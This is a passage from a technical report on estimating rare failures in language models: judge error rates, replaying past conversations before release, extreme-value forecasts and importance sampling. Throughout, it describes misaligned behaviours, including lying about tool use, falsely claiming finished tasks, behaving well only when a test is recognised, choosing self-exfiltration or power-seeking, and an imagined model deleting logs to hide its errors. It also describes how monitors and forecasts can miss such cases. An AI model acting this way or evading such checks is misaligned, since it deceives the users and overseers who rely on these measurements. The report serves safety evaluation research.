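The calculations so far assume that the judge is always right. A judge's sensitivity is the share of cases of misbehaviour that it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless outputs that it does not flag. Suppose that a million outputs contain 10 cases of misbehaviour, and that a judge has 90 per cent sensitivity and 99.9 per cent specificity.

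| | Misbehaviour | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9 | 1,000 | 1,009 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 998,990 | 998,991 |
| Total | 10 | 999,990 | 1,000,000 |

The judge finds 9 of the 10 cases, but only 9 of its 1,009 flags (0.9 per cent) are right, because only one case occurs in every 100,000 runs. If the same judge assessed 122 runs of which 10 were bad, it would find 9 of them and raise about 0.1 false alarms, so almost every flag would be right. A developer who tests a judge on a set where misbehaviour is common will therefore overestimate how reliable its flags will be in ordinary use.

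Psychologists had the same problem with tests for uncommon conditions. Meehl and Rosen (1955), in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, argued that a diagnostic test is efficient only if it leads to more correct decisions than the base rate alone would. The judge above does not meet this standard, because it makes 1,001 mistakes in a million outputs, while someone who called every output harmless would make 10. But this comparison treats a missed case and a false alarm as equally bad. The judge is still worth using if finding one real case matters more than dealing with about 111 false alarms, as it might well if the case involves an agent attacking another company.

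Subtracting the expected false alarms does not give a reliable count of the real cases. If the judge's specificity were 99.91 per cent instead of 99.9, it would raise about 900 false alarms instead of 1,000, a difference ten times the number of real cases. Measuring specificity precisely enough would require a very large sample. By the rule of three, showing that a judge wrongly flags at most one harmless output in a million requires testing it on three million outputs known to be harmless without a false alarm.

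Testers usually handle false alarms with a two-stage review. A fast automated judge screens every output, and a slower, more accurate reviewer, often a person, reads those it flags. AISI combined automated scanning with expert analysis after its incident. In the example, a person who spent ten minutes on each of the 1,009 flagged outputs would need about 168 hours, or four working weeks, to find nine cases. If the outputs were long agent runs that took an hour each to read, the review would take about half a year. AISI has also scanned around 40,000 transcripts of past evaluations, according to iTnews. At 99.9 per cent specificity, that many harmless transcripts would produce about 40 false alarms, which a small team could check.

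A second automated judge can reduce the human work. If it had 90 per cent sensitivity and 99 per cent specificity, and its errors were independent of the first judge's, it would pass on about 8 real cases and 10 false alarms, but the two judges together would miss about 2 of the 10 real cases. Their errors are unlikely to be independent, however. Littlewood and Strigini make this point about separately written versions of a program, which tend to fail on the same inputs because some inputs are harder than others. Similarly, a harmless feature that makes an output look suspicious to one model may make it look suspicious to another.

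Reviewing the flagged outputs cannot recover cases that the first judge missed. Checking a random sample of the others helps little when misses are this rare. A person who read 3,000 unflagged outputs and found nothing could conclude only that at most about one in 1,000 was a missed case. That limit would allow for almost 1,000 misses even if there were only one. Testers can instead plant known examples of misbehaviour and count how many the judge catches, but this measures the judge's sensitivity only to the kinds they thought to plant.

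A clean record is also weaker evidence if the judge misses cases. If the judge catches a share s of true cases, the upper bound rises from 3/n to about 3/(s × n). At 90 per cent sensitivity, a bound of one in a million requires 3.3 million clean tests. At 69 per cent, the sensitivity of OpenAI's classifier on its wider set of severe and borderline cases, it requires about 4.3 million. The classifier caught 20 of 21 clear cases, but that sample is too small to rule out a true sensitivity as low as 76 per cent. If a judge cannot recognise a new kind of misbehaviour, s is zero for that kind, and no number of clean tests can bound its rate.

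## Can replayed conversations reveal rare failures?

When OpenAI had GPT-6 Astra redo past coding tasks, it was using a method that it calls Deployment Simulation. A tester who writes prompts has to guess which situations will make a model misbehave. Replaying past conversations removes much of the guesswork, because they contain real requests in roughly the proportions in which users make them. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, test a candidate model, meaning one that the developer has not yet released, in these steps:

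1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with an earlier model, after software has removed names and other identifying details.
2. Keep each conversation up to the chosen message, and delete the old model's reply and everything after it.
3. Have the candidate model write a new reply.
4. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet, and add them to the list.
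5. Have a judge, in this case GPT-5 Thinking, label the replies for each kind of misbehaviour on the list. The share it flags is the forecast.
6. After release, apply the same judge to the model's real replies and compare the two rates.

If the judge flags 20 of 200,000 replayed replies for lying about a tool, the forecast is 10 per 100,000. If the real rate turns out to be 15 per 100,000, the multiplicative error (the larger rate divided by the smaller) is 1.5.

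Replaying a random sample of real conversations can reveal failures triggered by cues that no tester would guess. Suppose that a model misbehaves in 9 per cent of conversations about fishing, and that one real conversation in 1,000 mentions fishing. A sample of 200,000 would contain about 200 of these conversations, and replaying them would produce about 18 bad replies.

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each were with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. They tracked 20 categories of behaviour. Eleven concern harmful content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and most of the others are forms of deception, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. They left out business accounts, coding agents, conversations with attached files and users who had not allowed OpenAI to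 use their data to improve its models. The forecasts therefore cover only part of what these models do.

### How accurate were the forecasts?

The GPT-5.4 forecasts were the strictest test because the researchers fixed them before looking at the outcomes. The table shows six of the 20 forecasts, including the best and the worst.

| Flags per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real | Error |
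|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.5 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5 across all the models. The method did best at forecasting lying about tools, where it correctly predicted that the rate would triple.

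However, according to the category figures that Williams and colleagues publish, a developer who simply assumed that GPT-5.4 would behave exactly like GPT-5.2 would also have had a median error of about 1.5. The replays did better than this assumption in 11 of the 20 categories, but no better on average by the statistical measure that the researchers had chosen in advance. They did better in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the changes developers most need to know about. But developers can't tell beforehand which categories will change that much, and a forecast of no change is bound to look poor on categories selected because they changed.

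The researchers also compared the replays with OpenAI's "challenging prompts", which are real conversations chosen because earlier models misbehaved in them. In 13 cases across three releases, the rate of a type of harmful content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The replays predicted the direction of the change in 12 of these cases (92 per cent) and the challenging prompts in seven (54 per cent). Three of the challenging prompts' six wrong predictions were about extremism. No model had failed any of the extremism prompts, so they predicted no change, which the researchers counted as wrong. Excluding extremism, the replays were right in nine of ten cases and the challenging prompts in seven.

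The history of the forecasts also weakens the result. The team registered its first set in March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release, and these did not clearly beat either alternative. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The new set beat the challenging prompts (p = 0.006, where p is the chance of an advantage at least this large if the methods were equally good). The researchers later corrected an error that had made the challenging prompts look worse than they were, which raised p to 0.047. They had seen the outcomes by then, so they do not present the corrected result as confirmation.

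Calculator hacking, the worst miss, means using a browser tool to do arithmetic while acting as though the model had searched the web. Bad luck in sampling can't explain the error, because 200,000 replies should have contained about 70 cases at the real rate, and the forecast corresponds to about three. Williams and colleagues then had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations, which removes any difference in what users asked. Most of the largest errors remained, so they came from differences between the simulation and the real product. With a perfect simulation, the largest error would have been about 2.5. The researchers suspect the software they used to generate replies, which differed from ChatGPT's, and they have since fixed this. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a later version of the simulation reproduces GPT-5.5's real rates of harmful content with a median error of 1.2. This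 compares a model with itself, so it measures only how realistic the simulation is. OpenAI had also published forecasts for GPT-5.5, but could not check them fairly because it had since changed the simulation.

Even an accurate forecast predicts what the judge will flag, which may differ from what the model does. If the judge wrongly flags 10 harmless replies in every 100,000 both before and after release, the two rates will agree and the error will stay hidden. Removing personal details may cause such errors. OpenAI suspects in its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) that this removal leads to false flags for fabricated facts.

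### Finding a fault that nobody was tracking

Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1. The researchers later had GPT-5.1 write new replies in old GPT-5 conversations, and their automated search found the behaviour. Old conversations can reveal a new fault because the candidate model writes the replies being checked. This test was retrospective, since OpenAI had already discovered the behaviour, but it shows that the search would have caught it before release. Calculator hacking was also the most common misaligned behaviour in the study, and Williams and colleagues describe its detection as limited evidence that the search is sensitive.

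A search of about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour. We can be 95 per cent confident that no new kind occurred more often than about once in 35,000 replies, assuming that the search never misses a kind that appears at least ten times and that there are at most ten new kinds to find.

An experiment with the monitor for OpenAI's coding agents suggests that the first assumption may be too optimistic. OpenAI took real cases of misbehaviour, removed the description of the relevant category from the monitor's instructions and ran the monitor again. The monitor still gave 95 per cent of the severity-3 cases a score of at least 2, but gave fewer than half of them a 3. OpenAI's reviewers mainly read cases scored 3 or 4, so they might never have seen most of these severe cases if the category had been new. OpenAI was working on extra checks to send unusual cases with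 lower scores to a reviewer.

### Agents and simulated tools

A chatbot can answer from the text of the conversation alone, but a coding agent depends on files and other computers that may have changed since the original run. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the damage that testers are trying to predict.

Williams and colleagues therefore had a second model simulate the tools' responses. This model could consult the original run, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only versions of network services. It could also run harmless commands on the copied code and return the real results. The original run helped it reproduce unexpected tool failures, such as a lost connection, which often lead agents to misbehave.

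The researchers tested this on about 120,000 runs by OpenAI employees. They showed another model a real ending and a simulated ending to the same run and asked which was real. It chose the simulated ending 11.6 per cent of the time without the extra information and 49.5 per cent with all of it, almost the 50 per cent expected from guessing. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own runs in this way, it misbehaved at rates close to those in the real runs.

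This realism may not extend to rare misbehaviour. The record of the original run is less useful when the new model takes a very different path, and rare misbehaviour often involves doing so. If the original model never opened a password store but the new one does, the simulator has to invent the contents. An implausible response could change what the new model does next, and this effect would barely show up in a comparison of thousands of mostly ordinary runs.

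### Does a model notice that it is in a replay?

Replays may also reduce the risk that a model behaves well only because it recognises a test. Constructed tests often contain cues such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called "solution.py". A replayed conversation has few such cues, because a real person wrote the messages for a real purpose. Williams and colleagues compared GPT-5.2's real conversations with replays and with several older tests of misalignment (scheming, or cheating to earn a better score), coding and mathematics.

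| Measure | Real use | Replays | Misalignment tests | Capability tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A separate copy of GPT-5.2 calls the conversation a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 99.99–100% | 98.89–100% |
| The model's reasoning mentions a test of its alignment | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.20–26.80% | 0% |
| The model reasons about how someone oversees or scores it | 0.12% | 0.076% | 61.87–76.03% | 0.84–29.06% |

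By all three measures, replays were far closer to real use than the misalignment tests were. Many of the real conversations that GPT-5.2 mistook for tests involved users trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

In this comparison, GPT-5.2 continued conversations containing its own earlier replies. A candidate model instead continues its predecessor's conversations, and might notice that the earlier replies do not sound like its own. The averages could also hide the cases that matter most. A reader of the forum post for *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* asked whether models become suspicious in the situations that interest safety researchers. Someone replied that tool errors and other surprises are one trigger. Tool failures also make misbehaviour more likely, so suspicion may be more common in the runs that testers most want to see.

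### Replays with public data

Only developers have access to their users' private conversations, but outside evaluators can use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users agreed to publication in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three models. The average prediction error was 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they used recent ChatGPT conversations. Predictions based on WildChat also correctly identified which of two models would misbehave more in 63.9 per cent of comparisons, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

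In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extended the test to five models. About 95 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the real rate, close enough to distinguish a fault that occurs once in 1,000 replies from one that occurs once in 100,000. The replays also reproduced GPT-5.1's calculator hacking at a similar rate to real use, even though the WildChat conversations were with much older models. Outsiders usually can't read a model's full reasoning, but hiding it from the judge raised the average error for misaligned behaviour only from 3.6 to 4.0.

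Forecast errors were about 37 times larger for the six categories most closely connected with agents, such as lying about tools, than for the others. WildChat is of little use for studying these categories because about two-thirds of the sampled conversations contain no more than two user messages, and 3 per cent consist only of a greeting.

Outsiders can also use WildChat to compare developers. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 of its prompts to 15 models from four companies and used GPT-5.4 to flag any reply it considered misaligned. For the 11 models that appeared in both comparisons, the ranking almost matched one from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates elaborate scenarios to test for serious misbehaviour. Everyday faults may indicate how a model will behave when the stakes are high, but they could also largely determine Petri's overall scores, in which case the match would be weak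 evidence about rare, serious failures. Sheahan and Carroll do not know which explanation is right. They also warn that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. The ranking barely changed when they used a different judge, but that was also an OpenAI model.

### Below one in 200,000

OpenAI says the lowest rate its experiments can measure is about one case in 200,000 messages. A fault that occurs at that rate has a 37 per cent chance of not appearing in a sample of 200,000 replies. Forecasts of slightly higher rates are also uncertain. The forecast for extremism, 1.3 per 100,000, corresponds to only two or three flagged replies in a sample of that size.

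More replays make it possible to detect rarer failures, and OpenAI sees it as an advantage that coverage grows with computing power instead of with the labour of writing tests. But even a million replays have only about a 10 per cent chance of including a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. For such failures, Williams and colleagues suggest a form of importance sampling that draws more of the sample from conversations in which misbehaviour is likely.

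Old conversations, however many are replayed, cannot reveal how a model behaves in situations they do not contain. Hilton's imagined model that waits until 2032 to misbehave would pass every replay of conversations from 2026. If a candidate is the first model that can make payments, it could not misuse that ability in any old conversation. The agents behind the Hugging Face attack exchanged messages with one another, which would not have happened in any earlier single-user chat. Users also change what they ask for as models improve and with the season. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a fault often varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next, although changes to ChatGPT's instructions may have caused some of this variation.

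A replay also covers only one turn, which is a single reply in a chat or the last stretch of work in an agent's run. The predecessor wrote the earlier replies, so the candidate never has to deal with the consequences of its own. This seems to matter little for the behaviours that the researchers tracked. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts. Replaying GPT-5.2's conversations instead of GPT-5.4's own changed the estimates by a factor of at most about 2.5, and that includes the effect of inheriting another model's replies. But a judge can recognise the tracked behaviours in a single reply. An agent that copies a password on Monday and uses it on Thursday might do nothing that looks wrong in either turn alone. Testers would have to let the candidate act for the whole week to see the connection.

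## Can a small test predict failures at a larger scale?

A model that passes 1,000 tests may have come close to failing some of them, but a count of failures leaves out these near misses. Jones and colleagues use near misses to forecast failures in deployments up to about a thousand times larger than the test. They start from each query's elicitation probability p, the chance that one sampled answer shows the behaviour being tested for. A model that answers each query once will almost certainly pass both a query with p = 0.0001 and one with p = 0.000001, but it is 100 times as likely to fail the first. If the highest values of p rise steadily as testers try more queries, testers can extend the trend to more queries than they could ever try.

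### Three measures of deployment risk

Suppose a deployed model receives n queries with elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ. The method forecasts aggregate risk, behaviour frequency and worst-query risk.

| Measure | Meaning | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | Highest elicitation probability among the n queries | max(p₁, …, pₙ) |
| Behaviour frequency | Share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold τ | P(p(x) > τ) |
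| Aggregate risk | Chance of at least one failure if the model answers each query once | 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ) |

Worst-query risk matters most when someone who finds a query that causes a failure can reuse or share it, while aggregate risk matters most when a single failure would be a disaster.

All three forecasts depend on one curve, Q(n), the elicitation probability that one query in n reaches or exceeds. The forecast of worst-query risk is Q(n). To forecast behaviour frequency, testers find the n at which Q(n) equals the threshold and predict a frequency of 1/n. To forecast aggregate risk, they simulate n queries, taking the common elicitation probabilities from the test and the rarest ones from the forecast of Q(n).

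### Extending a line

Jones and colleagues make the forecast in these steps:

1. Measure p for each test query.
2. Convert p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p). The score rises with p but has no upper limit, whereas p cannot exceed 1.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each, work out the survival probability S(ψ), the share of queries that score higher.
4. Fit a straight line, log S(ψ) = aψ + b, to these ten points by least squares.
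5. Extend the line to S = 1/n, which gives the score ψ = −(log n + b)/a, and convert it back with p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

If the line stays straight, every tenfold increase in queries multiplies −log p by the same factor. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the top 1 per cent have p of at least 0.000001 and the top 0.1 per cent have p of at least 0.0001. Between those two levels, −log p falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2, and the forecast assumes that it falls by a third again with each further tenfold increase in queries.

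| One query in | −log p | Score ψ | p | |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | −2.63 | 0.000001 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 9.2 | −2.22 | 0.0001 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | −1.81 | 0.002 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 4.1 | −1.41 | 0.017 | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 2.7 | −1.00 | 0.065 | Forecast |

In this example, Q(n) reaches one half only when n is about 2.4 billion, so the behaviour frequency for that threshold is one in 2.4 billion. The worst of a million queries would have a p of about 0.065, but the aggregate risk, the chance of at least one failure among the million, would be roughly 74 per cent, because many other queries would each add a small risk.

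If the model answered each of the 1,000 test queries once without failing, the rule of three would show only that its failure rate is below about three in 1,000. The line implies a rate of about 1.3 in a million, but about nine-tenths of that rate comes from the part of the line beyond the top 0.1 per cent, where the test has no data.

### Why the highest scores might form a line

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, such as peak river flows. Averages of many measurements tend towards a normal distribution whatever the measurements are like. Similarly, under fairly general conditions, the maximum of many draws tends towards one of three types of distribution. The first type describes heavy tails, in which values far above the previous record are fairly common, and another describes tails with a fixed upper limit. Between them is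 the Gumbel distribution, which gives the chance that the maximum stays below x as

exp(−e^(−(x − μ)/β))

where μ sets the location and β the spread. When x is large, the chance of exceeding it is close to e^(−(x − μ)/β). The logarithm of this is −(x − μ)/β, a straight line in x. Common scores say little about the tail, so the fit ignores them. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) describes this as standard practice in the field.

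The theory does not determine which of the three types fits a model's scores. Jones and colleagues choose the Gumbel type by analogy with training, in which a model's average loss (the negative log of the probability it gives to the right text) falls predictably as computing power grows. Searching n queries for the worst one is also a form of optimisation, so −log p might fall in a similar way. They offer this as an intuition, and the main evidence for the line is how well it forecasts.

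Even for the right type, the line is exact only in the limit. The maximum of many normally distributed scores tends towards a Gumbel distribution, but the normal distribution's tail is curved at any finite size, as Schwarzer and Niekum note in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026). A line through its highest points therefore tends to forecast scores that are too high. If the tail is heavier than the line assumes, the forecast tends to be too low, which is the more dangerous error.

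Ten points are too few to determine which type of tail applies. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, estimated a shape parameter that is zero for Gumbel tails, positive for heavy ones and negative for bounded ones. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, which used the 100 highest toxicity scores, adding noise to a model's inputs seemed to raise the parameter by 0.28. With 30,000 prompts, the difference shrank to 0.009. Zhou calculates that reliably detecting a difference of 0.1 takes at least 1,570 scores above the tail threshold. By the same formula, an estimate from ten scores would have a standard error of about 0.3.

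Zhou's larger samples give some support to the Gumbel assumption. After a transformation removed the upper limit on toxicity scores, the estimates for four open models ranged from −0.18 to almost zero. But these scores measure the toxicity of outputs and are not elicitation probabilities.

### Forecasting dangerous answers

Jones and colleagues first tested the method on questions about 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. For each substance, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual training to refuse wrote 100,000 queries intended to draw out harmful information. The researchers discarded queries that already contained the key word of the answer, because a real attacker would not know it. They calculated p, the probability that a model would reply with one particular harmful sentence, by multiplying the probabilities of the sentence's tokens, so they did not need to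 sample any answers.

The researchers divided the queries into small test sets and larger deployment sets, forecast the worst-query risk for each deployment set, and compared each forecast with the highest p in that set. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models. The baseline method fitted a normal distribution to all the scores, which is the same as assuming that −log p is log-normal, so it predicted the tail from typical behaviour.

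The table gives the average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten. It includes results from a second experiment with multiple-choice questions.

| Forecast | Line through the top ten | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk, dangerous answers | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency, dangerous answers | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk, dangerous answers | 1.3 | 2.5 |
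| Worst-query risk, multiple choice | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Behaviour frequency, multiple choice | 1.05 | 4.10 |

The line did better than the baseline in every row, most clearly for behaviour frequency. It underestimated the worst-query risk of dangerous answers in 34 per cent of cases, compared with 72 per cent for the baseline. An unbiased method would underestimate it about half the time, so the line's estimates of this risk tend to be cautious.

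The forecasts of worst-query risk were within a factor of ten of the truth 72 per cent of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28 per cent must have been wrong by an average of at least 3.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 2,500. Larger tests improved the forecasts. When the researchers used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86 per cent were within a factor of ten.

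Jones and colleagues also used the forecasts to choose between two models for writing attacks, a cheap one that could write many queries and an expensive one that could write fewer but better queries. The forecasts were right about which option was more effective 63 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for always choosing the option that won more often. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79 per cent of the time.

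### Forecasting misaligned choices

The second experiment comes closer to misaligned behaviour because nobody was trying to provoke it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 100,000 system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model) for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine. It also wrote 107 questions with two possible answers, of which 41 tested for power-seeking, 33 for self-preservation and 33 for self-exfiltration, in which a model copies its weights or other important information to an outside location. The researchers put each question to the same model under different system prompts and measured the probability of the misaligned answer. The "queries" in this experiment are the system prompts, and the forecast is about the one most likely to produce the misaligned answer.

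The forecast of this highest probability was wrong by an average of 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. But many questions needed no forecast, because at least one system prompt in the test had already made the misaligned answer the more likely one. On the remaining questions, the average error was 0.14 for the forecast and 0.18 for the baseline, a much smaller advantage. When the researchers combined answers to ten questions into one score, the baseline was slightly more accurate, with an average error of 0.06 compared with 0.07 for the forecast.

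### Later tests on other models

The models in these experiments are all Anthropic models from 2024. Schwarzer and Niekum later tested the method on eleven open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. They used WildChat prompts marked as toxic and measured the probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. With test sets of 44 prompts, every model's forecasts were too low at some deployment sizes. At each model's worst deployment size, the true risk was typically between 5 times the forecast (for Gemma 3 1B) and 246 times (for Gemma 3 27B). Neither family showed a steady trend with model size.

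These test sets were less than half the size of the smallest that Jones and colleagues used, which may explain some of the error. However, larger sets do not always prevent large errors. In one example that Schwarzer and Niekum chose to illustrate a large error, the forecast used 250 test prompts and was too low by a factor of about 60.

The forecasts are also too high in some cases and too low in others. Schwarzer and Niekum tried the method on five other scores, including the length of a reply and a toxicity rating. With 5,000 test prompts, the forecasts were too high on average for four of the five, perhaps because those scores level off near an upper limit. For a score based on the probability of harmful words, the average forecast was too low with 1,000 test prompts and too high with 25,000. A developer therefore can't correct the forecasts by adding a fixed safety margin.

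The fitting method causes part of the tendency to forecast too high. It treats the highest of 1,000 scores as a one-in-1,000 case, but by luck that score is sometimes a one-in-10,000 case, which makes the fitted line too steep. Schwarzer and Niekum calculated the average effect for a perfectly straight tail. When the deployment is ten times the size of the test, the forecast score is on average about right for a deployment 22 times the size of the test. A different way of assigning ranks to the top scores would remove this bias, but not the random error from fitting so few points.

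Pernice and Aranguri suggest in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts* that the line may have more to do with how harmful a dataset's prompts are than with how a model's outputs vary in a given scenario. If so, the forecast applies to further queries from the same source, but queries from a different source could produce a different line for the same model.

### Queries that the test does not contain

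Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. They hope that past usage or a small trial release can supply suitable test queries, as replays of real traffic do. But they acknowledge that attackers may adapt and users may find new uses for a model.

Even when the distribution stays the same, a small sample may contain no example of the most dangerous kind of query. If this kind makes up a share ε of all queries, the chance that m test queries miss it while n deployment queries include it is

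(1 − ε)^m × [1 − (1 − ε)^n]

A kind of query that makes up one in 10,000 has a 90 per cent chance of being absent from 1,000 test queries but present among 100,000 deployment queries. The ten highest test scores then come entirely from other kinds of query, and the line fitted to them describes only those kinds. The forecast could be far wrong for the imagined bookkeeping model, which deletes a log entry only after a costly error that nobody else can see. On ordinary days, its elicitation probability for deleting the entry might be no higher than a sound model's, so there would be no near misses from which to extrapolate.

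A slight change in the mix of queries can have the same effect. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two distributions can be almost identical by common measures of overall difference while their worst queries differ by any amount. Two very dangerous queries in every million can be enough to create this gap. They also tested a larger change, using a game where prompts are meant to make a model reveal a secret password. Before the change, the forecast was wrong by a factor of about 60 because they had deliberately made the strongest attacks rare. When the test contained only the mildest type of attack, the error rose to a factor of about 5,000.

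Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecasting method. During training, they repeatedly divide a large set of prompts into a small test set and a large deployment set, and adjust the model to reduce the forecast's error. In the password game, this reduced the squared error on new passwords by a factor of about 60. A version designed to change the model as little as possible reduced the squared error on toxic WildChat prompts by a factor of 3.2. However, the training needs examples of the rare prompts, so it can't prepare a model for kinds of prompts that nobody has collected. They also warn that a model may learn to lower its risk score without becoming safer.

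### Short outputs and stated choices

A score based on a short output can miss much of the behaviour it is meant to measure. In the password game, the score is the probability that the first token of the reply is the password. Schwarzer and Niekum drew 8,064 longer replies from a model before this training and found that it leaked the password in 388 of them, including 170 where the leak came only after the first token. In their early training runs on toxic prompts, the probability of an offensive first word fell by dozens of orders of magnitude, but the models they checked no longer gave usable replies and mostly produced asterisks.

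The single harmful sentence in the first experiment has a similar weakness, because a model could word the same information in many other ways. Jones and colleagues therefore ran a smaller check with Claude 3.5 Haiku, drawing 100 to 500 answers per query and counting any that contained the key word. Forecasts of worst-query risk for up to 10,000 queries had an average error of 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 1.5. The result is encouraging, but the check covers only fairly common failures. A query with p = 0.001 has a 90 per cent chance of producing no failure in 100 answers, so its measured p would usually be zero.

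The probability p is harder to calculate when a model reasons before answering. The probability of an answer depends on the reasoning before it, and a model could write countless different chains of reasoning, so the token probabilities for one chain do not give the overall p. Importance sampling may help to measure small values of p with less computation, and Angell and colleagues combine it with forecasts for unseen queries. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2025) found importance sampling more accurate than a different kind of extrapolation, which fits a distribution to a model's internal scores for a single output token.

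The multiple-choice answers are an even more distant stand-in for actions. In one question, a government agency wants help, and the model chooses whether it would prefer to analyse data for existing policies or create new ones. Jones and colleagues count creating new policies as power-seeking, although a person could choose it because the work sounds more interesting. They caution that such answers may not reflect what a model does with more open-ended prompts. The model must also answer immediately, with one token. An agent that copies its weights to another server has to think of doing so, find a way in and carry out a series of commands, and the probability of an answer letter measures none of these steps.

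## How can a very small failure probability be measured?

Jones and colleagues start their forecasts from the elicitation probability of each test query, but ordinary sampling cannot measure that probability when it is very small. If a model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 times, about 95 per cent of tests that sample 500 answers will contain no harmful ones. The tester then records zero, as they probably would if the true probability were one in 10 billion. Wu and Hilton, who defined this estimation problem for language models in 2024, note that an average that is almost always zero cannot distinguish 10⁻¹⁰ from 10⁻²⁰.

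Taking more samples reduces the error only slowly. An estimate with a typical error of 10 per cent needs about 100 observed cases, which means about 100 billion samples for a behaviour that occurs once in a billion. Rare-event methods need far fewer samples because they make the behaviour more common in the sample and then correct the estimate to account for this.

### Sampling from a different model

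Importance sampling draws outputs from a proposal model, an altered version of the tested model that often shows the behaviour. It weights each output by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the proposal model. An output's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it (*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, 2026). A tester who can read both models' token probabilities can therefore calculate each output's weight exactly.

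Let P(o) be the probability that the original model gives output o to a fixed input x, and A(o) the probability that the altered model gives it. As before, B(o) is 1 if the judge finds the behaviour in o and 0 if not. The elicitation probability is the sum over all possible outputs

p(x) = Σ P(o) × B(o)

Multiplying and dividing each term by A(o) leaves the sum unchanged:

p(x) = Σ A(o) × [P(o)/A(o)] × B(o)

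This is the average of [P(o)/A(o)] × B(o) over outputs drawn from the altered model. The tester can estimate it by drawing k outputs from that model, adding up the weights of those that show the behaviour, and dividing by k.

Suppose the true probability is 0.0001 and the proposal model shows the behaviour 20 per cent of the time.

| 500 samples | Original model | Proposal model |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cases | 0.05 | 100 |
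| Mean weight of a case | 1 | 0.0005 |
| Average estimate | 0.05 × 1 / 500 = 0.0001 | 100 × 0.0005 / 500 = 0.0001 |
| Typical error, as a share of the true value | About 450% | About 9%, if all cases have equal weight |

Ordinary sampling would need 1.25 million samples to reach the same 9 per cent. The ideal proposal would produce only outputs that show the behaviour, in the same proportions as the original model produces them. Every weight would then equal p(x), so a single sample would give the exact answer. Nobody can build this proposal directly, because its definition contains the unknown p(x).

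### When the proposal misses a route

A model can usually produce the same behaviour in several ways, and a proposal may make some of them common while leaving others rare. Suppose the imagined bookkeeping model, in one fixed situation, hides an error either by deleting the log entry or by overwriting it. Each method has a probability of 0.00005, so the total is again 0.0001.

| Route | Original model | Proposal model | Weight |
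|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes the entry | 0.00005 | 0.2 | 0.00025 |
| Overwrites the entry | 0.00005 | 0.000001 | 50 |

In 99.95 per cent of tests with 500 samples, the proposal never overwrites an entry. The estimate is then about 0.00005, half the true value, and it looks reliable because the 100 or so observed cases all have similar weights. In the remaining 0.05 per cent of tests, a single overwritten entry adds 50/500, or 0.1, and the estimate is about 1,000 times too high. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many tests is correct, but almost no single test gives a value close to that average. If overwriting made up 99 per cent of the true probability instead of half, the usual estimate would be 100 times too low.

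Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, separate the two sources of error in a formula. If r is the share of the proposal's outputs that show the behaviour and N is the number of samples, the variance of the estimate, relative to the square of the true probability, is

(1/N) × [(1 − r)/r + D/r]

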